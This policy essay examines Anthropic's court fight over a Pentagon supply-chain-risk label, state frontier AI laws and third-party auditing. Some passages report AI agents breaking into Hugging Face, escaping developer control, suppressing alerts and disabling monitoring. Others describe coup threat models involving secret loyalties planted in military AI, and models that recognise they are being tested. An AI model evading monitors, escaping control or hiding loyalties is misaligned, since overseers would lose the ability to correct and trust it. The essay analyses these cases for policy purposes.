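Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the § 4713 designation. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 act was about sabotage and other malicious conduct. Katsas read "manipulate" more broadly, to mean something like "arrange, operate, or control" (the wording is from Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training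 it to refuse certain tasks.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply altered updates. The majority did not need to believe that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, a claim the government had dropped.

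Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that the judges disagreed over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026).

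Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under laws with different wording. Section 3252 requires "an adversary", and a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not obviously one. Section 4713 uses the broader term "any person". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision.

The courts disagreed about the Constitution as well as the statutes. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim about a separate designation, which Hegseth made in the same week as the one Lin reviewed. The majority also thought that giving Anthropic a hearing first would not have changed Hegseth's decision, whereas Lin refused to assume so. Lin was judging a much broader set of penalties, including the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but that may not fully explain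 the difference. A judge could reasonably see those penalties as punishment and the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work as caution. However, Lin also found the § 3252 designation retaliatory, and it was narrow too.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The worry is reasonable, because most software suppliers limit what their products do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In the majority's favour, Congress had already used the word "adversary" in the older law but chose "any person" for the newer one.

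On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order was still before the Ninth Circuit in October.

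### Why a military might reject such terms

A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Even a rule that sounds clear can be hard to apply in combat. An air-defence system may have only seconds to fire, which leaves little time for a human decision and none for a discussion with the supplier. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception.

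The Pentagon also can't fully check what it is buying. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that nobody can inspect them like hardware. Lin thought the Pentagon's own testing addressed this concern, which was a fair conclusion on the evidence before the court. But the concern had some merit, because a model's awareness that it is being tested, already a problem for auditors, can also mislead a buyer.

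Another argument is that voters can remove the president and Congress but not Amodei. Congress can change surveillance law if it is out of date. If one company can impose its own policy through a contract, so can another with worse judgment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. Thayer, whose brief was the only one on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

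These are good reasons not to buy Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court in May that the Pentagon could simply have chosen not to buy it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The same reasons may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, since cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not do that. But they don't justify stopping an engine maker from using Claude in its advertising department, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to order this.

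### Retaliation without an AI law

Hegseth acted against Anthropic under procurement and national security law, and Trump announced the government-wide ban on social media. Neither needed an AI statute, so leaving AI unregulated would not have protected the company. Opponents of AI regulation can cite the case as proof that officials will abuse power over AI companies, but it also supports the argument, made by people who want a strong regulator, that officials who wish to hurt a company already have the means.

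A new government power to hold back models before release could still make matters worse. The blacklisting threatened Anthropic's sales to the government and its contractors, but the company could keep selling to everyone else. An agency with the new power, whether a safety regulator or an intelligence service, could stop a developer from selling a new model to anyone.

The courts protected Anthropic, but not completely. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, less than a month after they began. By then, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that the company's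 revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the measures were already on hold.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. Lin struck down the parallel designation under a second law, but the government needed to win under only one, so Pentagon contractors still cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work.

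Anthropic could afford to fight for most of a year. A smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms on February 27, and there would have been no lawsuit to learn from. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared treatment like Anthropic's, and 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the dangers of AI.

Section 3252 imposed specific duties on the Secretary, and Lin could check whether Hegseth had performed them. Section 4713 has a broader definition and an exception for urgency, which left Anthropic with much less to rely on. A law that gives officials power over AI companies will be harder to abuse if it lists narrow grounds for action and requires a hearing before any penalty. Exceptions for urgency can undo both protections, so the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders matter. The official who assesses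 a company's risk should not also be negotiating with it, as Michael was.

### From a contract dispute to the seizure of power

Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also part of a larger worry that advanced AI could help a few people take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that a plotter needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners gave up partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would no longer need their consent.

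Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, so that military robots pass every safety test and later turn on the government that bought them. A small group inside a company or a government could also keep the most capable models to itself and use their skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until no one could stop it. These risks come from executives as well as officials, so they are not a reason to leave either group unchecked.

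The proposed safeguards are meant to ensure that a coup would again need many people's cooperation. Developers would train their models to refuse to help with a coup and write the same rule into their government contracts. Independent experts would search models for secret loyalties. Developers would share their most powerful systems with several institutions so that no single faction had exclusive access, and governments would buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

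The Pentagon dispute shows how hard some of these safeguards would be to keep in place, even though it was nothing like a coup. Officials asked only for lawful uses and defended themselves in court. But a model that refuses to help with a coup may also refuse an order that officials insist is lawful, and training it to refuse could count as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading. One company's refusal also achieves little if a rival signs a contract the same day.

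Buying from several suppliers would make it harder for one executive to plant a secret loyalty throughout the armed forces, but it would also make it easier for a government to drop any supplier that objected. Michael has already promised that the Pentagon will "never again" depend on a single AI model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

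The argument itself is open to doubt. It assumes that armies and ministries will hand a great deal of work to machines, which would take years and give legislators time to object. Competition between developers may also prevent any group from having the best models to itself for long. Sharing powerful models more widely would give thieves more targets, and auditors have no reliable way to find secret loyalties yet.

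Deciding what counts as a coup may be the hardest problem. After a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and a model trained to resist a coup would have to treat one as the usurper. If the developer alone had written the rule, Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would be fair. Congress could address much of that complaint by writing the rule itself, for example by banning the use of autonomous weapons against Americans. A company that trained its model to respect such a ban would be following the law, and officials would find it harder to call that a supply-chain risk.

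## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the first American laws written for them come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) start to apply a year later. All three let a developer write its own safety standard and then hold the developer to it. The Trump administration prefers a single, light national standard and has tried to discourage other states from passing such laws.

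### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (full text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

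A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the measures that would reduce the danger, the use of outside assessors, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

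A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

SB 53 also covers models that have not been released to the public. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

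"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

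Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The definition covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
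- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and a court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each one. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a much smaller share of Google's.

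### The company writes the standard

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The imaginary developer with the 99 percent rule for hospital break-ins could publish that rule, follow it and owe no fine, even if the rule was weak.

There is a good argument for leaving the standard to the company. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic's tests of automated research support this, since a statute that required them would still require them now that they have been outgrown. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure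 leaves room for experiment and does not make companies wait for approval before release.

The main objection is that a company's safety standard doesn't need outside approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. SB 53 would make a company explain such a retreat publicly but would not prevent it.

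The design also gives companies a reason to promise less. The state can fine a company for breaking any specific commitment in its framework, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "we consider appropriate mitigations" to a number. A developer must still address the dangers covered by the ten required topics, but it can do so vaguely.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December but negotiated amendments that became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, but kept some of New York's own provisions.

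New York kept a faster deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. The clock starts when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has happened, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, so the company can't wait until it is certain to report. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep information about their ownership and business on file with the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

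Illinois added a compulsory audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The duties start in two stages, set out in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and in a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft.

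| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger due | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
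| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework due | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Audits begin | None | None | January 1, 2028 |

The Illinois audit is useful because a developer that says it followed its framework may be wrong or lying. But the audit only checks whether the developer followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The developer also picks the auditor, and Illinois has no system for licensing auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

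Other states have started to work out who qualifies as an AI auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

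### The first year of SB 53

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By September it had released three more models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

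OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it says the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project answers that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control, which is what went wrong at Hugging Face.

A judge could settle this dispute by comparing two sets of documents, without deciding how dangerous GPT-6 Astra is. That is a strength of SB 53, because courts are much better at comparing documents than at judging how dangerous a model is. But the complaint exists only because OpenAI promised tiers, and the Midas Project would have had less to accuse it of if its framework had been vaguer. The penalty would also be small, at most $3 million for three violations.

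California found that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was hurt and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, so the break-in could have qualified only under the clause on deception, which requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. The legislature meant the reporting system to give early warning of disasters, but most of its triggers require that someone has already been killed or injured.

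State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also asked for a stronger law, one that would have developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through outsiders' security. Such a rule would presumably have required OpenAI to do this monitoring before July, so the company is in effect admitting that the existing law was too narrow.

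Nobody outside the government yet knows how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first anonymized summary. If the summary contains no incidents, the public won't know whether the year was safe or the law defines incidents too narrowly.

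*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how California should carry out SB 53. It starts from the problem that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand AI's risks, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Companies design their own safety practices, and the government checks what they say about them.

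Singer and colleagues think the law is a critical first step but see three gaps. California needs more organisations that can evaluate models well. It also needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Finally, it does not yet have a way to deal with AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make the technology advance too fast for any yearly review of a framework to keep up.

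Checking whether companies comply is the least developed part so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted, before the law took effect, that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about risk tiers fits that prediction, since it came from a nonprofit that read OpenAI's documents. The state will also have to compete for people who can do such work. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

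### Public promises as evidence

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He claimed unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both claims come from general laws much older than SB 53.

According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the attack on Hugging Face was too minor to require a report under SB 53, most of the others probably were too.

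The unfair competition law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework faces only fines. A court order about how it tests its models would affect a company of OpenAI's size more than a fine of a few million dollars.

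Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and cites the company's own October report that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Even a weak published framework can therefore help a plaintiff, because it records what the company said it would do, and a later incident report may show that the company did something else.

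This could also make developers less candid. OpenAI published more about its failures than the law required, and the state is using some of it in court. SB 53 limits the damage by requiring some publication and by forbidding materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But it doesn't require the kind of detail that OpenAI volunteered.

In a reply quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet. OpenAI's objection to selective enforcement deserves to be taken seriously after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, since an elected attorney general could also go after an unpopular company. But Bonta has to convince a judge before OpenAI loses anything, whereas Hegseth's measures took effect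 first and Anthropic had to go to court to remove them.

A state may also be too lenient. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That gives the state a reason not to push the companies too hard. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, and other states can act if California doesn't. Pennsylvania, for example, joined a coalition of attorneys general that demanded information from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

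### What whistleblower protection adds

Without regular inspections, a developer's employees are the people most likely to know that it has broken its framework. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or to prevent such reports by contract. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate.

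A covered employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This resembles the test Judge Lin applied to the Pentagon but puts a heavier burden on the party accused of retaliation. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and send the reports every quarter to officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

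This would help in cases like that of the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in. An email to a superior can count as a protected disclosure, and if superiors reject it, the employee can go to the attorney general and still be protected. A warning sent through the anonymous channel would also have reached the directors, who might have been less concerned about the release schedule. None of this requires anyone to fix the problem, but it makes it harder for executives to say later that they didn't know.

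SB 53 would do less to protect the employees who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI over safety in 2026. They can no longer be fired, though a contract might still penalize them for speaking. SB 53 limits such contracts only for disclosures to the recipients it lists, so it doesn't protect someone who talks to a newspaper. The Los Angeles Times describes a public reckoning over insiders' claims that AI is developing too fast and threatens humanity's existence. A warning that broad may be correct, but SB 53 doesn't cover it if it identifies neither a violation nor a specific danger.

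The definition of a covered employee is also narrow. It includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a security flaw has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves for reports of violations. The engineer is in a weaker position if the flaw is dangerous but breaks no rule, which could happen often when companies write the rules.

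Whistleblower protection is most useful when a company's framework is detailed, because employees have little to report if the company has only promised to "take risks seriously." If it has promised to withhold a model until it passes a certain test, an employee can report that the model failed and the company released it anyway.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

Supporters of federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, first tried to pass it through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One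 AI Rulebook*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so this one put pressure on states through the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

The administration also intervened in Utah, a Republican state, where the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia had proposed HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, though voters may have had many other reasons for choosing him.

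The wider effect of this pressure is uncertain. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July 1, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell less sharply, from 121 to 109, and states focused more on child safety, which Trump's order had exempted. Brennen found no simple link with party control or the amount of broadband money a state stood to lose. New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws after the order.

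In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still have enforced laws of general application, so Bonta could probably still have brought claims like those against OpenAI.

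Fiefia was among 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected tech companies to use the freeze in court against many other state laws. The worry is plausible because the line between developing and deploying a model is hard to draw. A law that bars chatbots from encouraging suicide regulates a product, but the company may have to retrain its model to comply. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of the preemption clause.

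In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose main innovation is a system of licensed private verifiers. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the central subjects of all three state laws. A separate clause would protect state rules for minors.

On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make section 9(b) a floor, allowing states to keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

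### One national rulebook or several

The usual argument for a single federal rule is about cost. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is expensive and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for tech companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on the group's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of very large companies.

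*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* makes a better argument, about democracy. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state in effect decides for everyone, including people in other states who can't vote there. This undermines the idea of states as laboratories whose experiments others can copy or reject. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and a testing office that no state can match.

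Defenders of state laws reply that the patchwork is much smaller than the number of bills suggests. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies survey of 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. The frontier laws are close copies of one another, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. This answers the complaint about cost better than the one about democracy, since Thierer objects to states setting a national standard.

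SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York's law has a similar provision. A good federal standard could therefore replace much of the state paperwork without preempting state laws.

States are also a check on the federal government. The president controls the federal agencies that would enforce a national law but can't dismiss California's attorney general. If a future administration enforced the law only against its critics, or not at all, states with their own statutes could still act against the companies it spared. They could do little to protect the companies it attacked, and each additional enforcer is another official who might abuse their power. The case for several enforcers is stronger when their powers are as limited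 as those in SB 53, under which an attorney general can at most ask a court for a fine.

A federal floor would give both sides part of what they want. Every state would have at least the federal protections, and companies would get a common minimum, though not the single rulebook they asked for. Where state rules differ only in strictness, companies can follow the strictest one. For example, a developer with 15 days to report in one state and 72 hours in another can report everything within 72 hours.

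Laws that differ in kind are harder to rank by strictness. Illinois requires faster reports than the June draft did, and it covers models that deceive their developers, which the draft left out. But the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so it might have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Unless Congress says whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, companies and states will fight about it in court.

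## When the audited firm pays the auditor: Gujarat's factories and the Boeing 737 MAX

Illinois will let large AI developers choose their own auditors. Other industries have worked this way for decades. The best evidence on how well it works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator let four economists change the arrangement for half of a group of factories and keep it for the rest. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because many of the people who checked the aircraft for the government were Boeing employees.

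### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

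The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the audits were unreliable (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. Careful auditors had to charge more for reports their clients would like less, and auditors who became known for leniency could expect more business.

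### Four changes, tested together

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system with four features:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. **A central pool.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
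3. **Re-measurement.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. Those auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19 percent in that band and 59 percent above the limit.

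Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new system still reported far more plants as just below the particulate limit than the colleges did.

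Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

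The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened to close a plant or disconnected its utilities over 70 percent of the time when the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was only slightly over.

The Indian policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought the main result was too obvious to need a long, expensive trial, and called the old system a straw man. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The result may well be obvious, but Illinois legislators did not act on it in 2026.

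### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant in the new system got every change, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped, because the pollution they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else that changed then might have caused the jump.

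The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can take the money and still invent the readings. Re-checks help less if the auditor still depends on the client for next year's contract, and random assignment does little if a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part of the package could not expect the same results.

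The trial was also too short to show whether the audits would stay honest. After several years, the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

Gujarat adopted the reform slowly. The regulator approved it in 2012, but the revised scheme is dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie helped pay for the study). Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits whom. This protects factories from officials with a grudge, as well as the public from auditors who would go easy on a factory.

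India's national government issued its own audit rules in August 2025, which also assign auditors at random. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's findings prevail, with the reasons recorded in writing, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. This guards against corrupt auditors but makes the system only as trustworthy as the officer. An environmental researcher told the magazine that a bigger problem was that India rarely publishes audit findings, so outsiders cannot use them.

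### Honest information is useless if nobody acts on it

The same group of economists later worked with the Gujarat regulator to double the inspection rate at 481 of 960 plants, assigning the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been inspecting the plants it suspected most, up to ten times a year, and the researchers estimated that such targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

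Random selection is a good way to choose an auditor, but it can be a poor way to decide which factories to inspect when inspectors are scarce. This is a problem for anyone who fears vindictive officials, because an inspector who is free to keep returning to the dirtiest factory can also keep returning to one owned by a critic.

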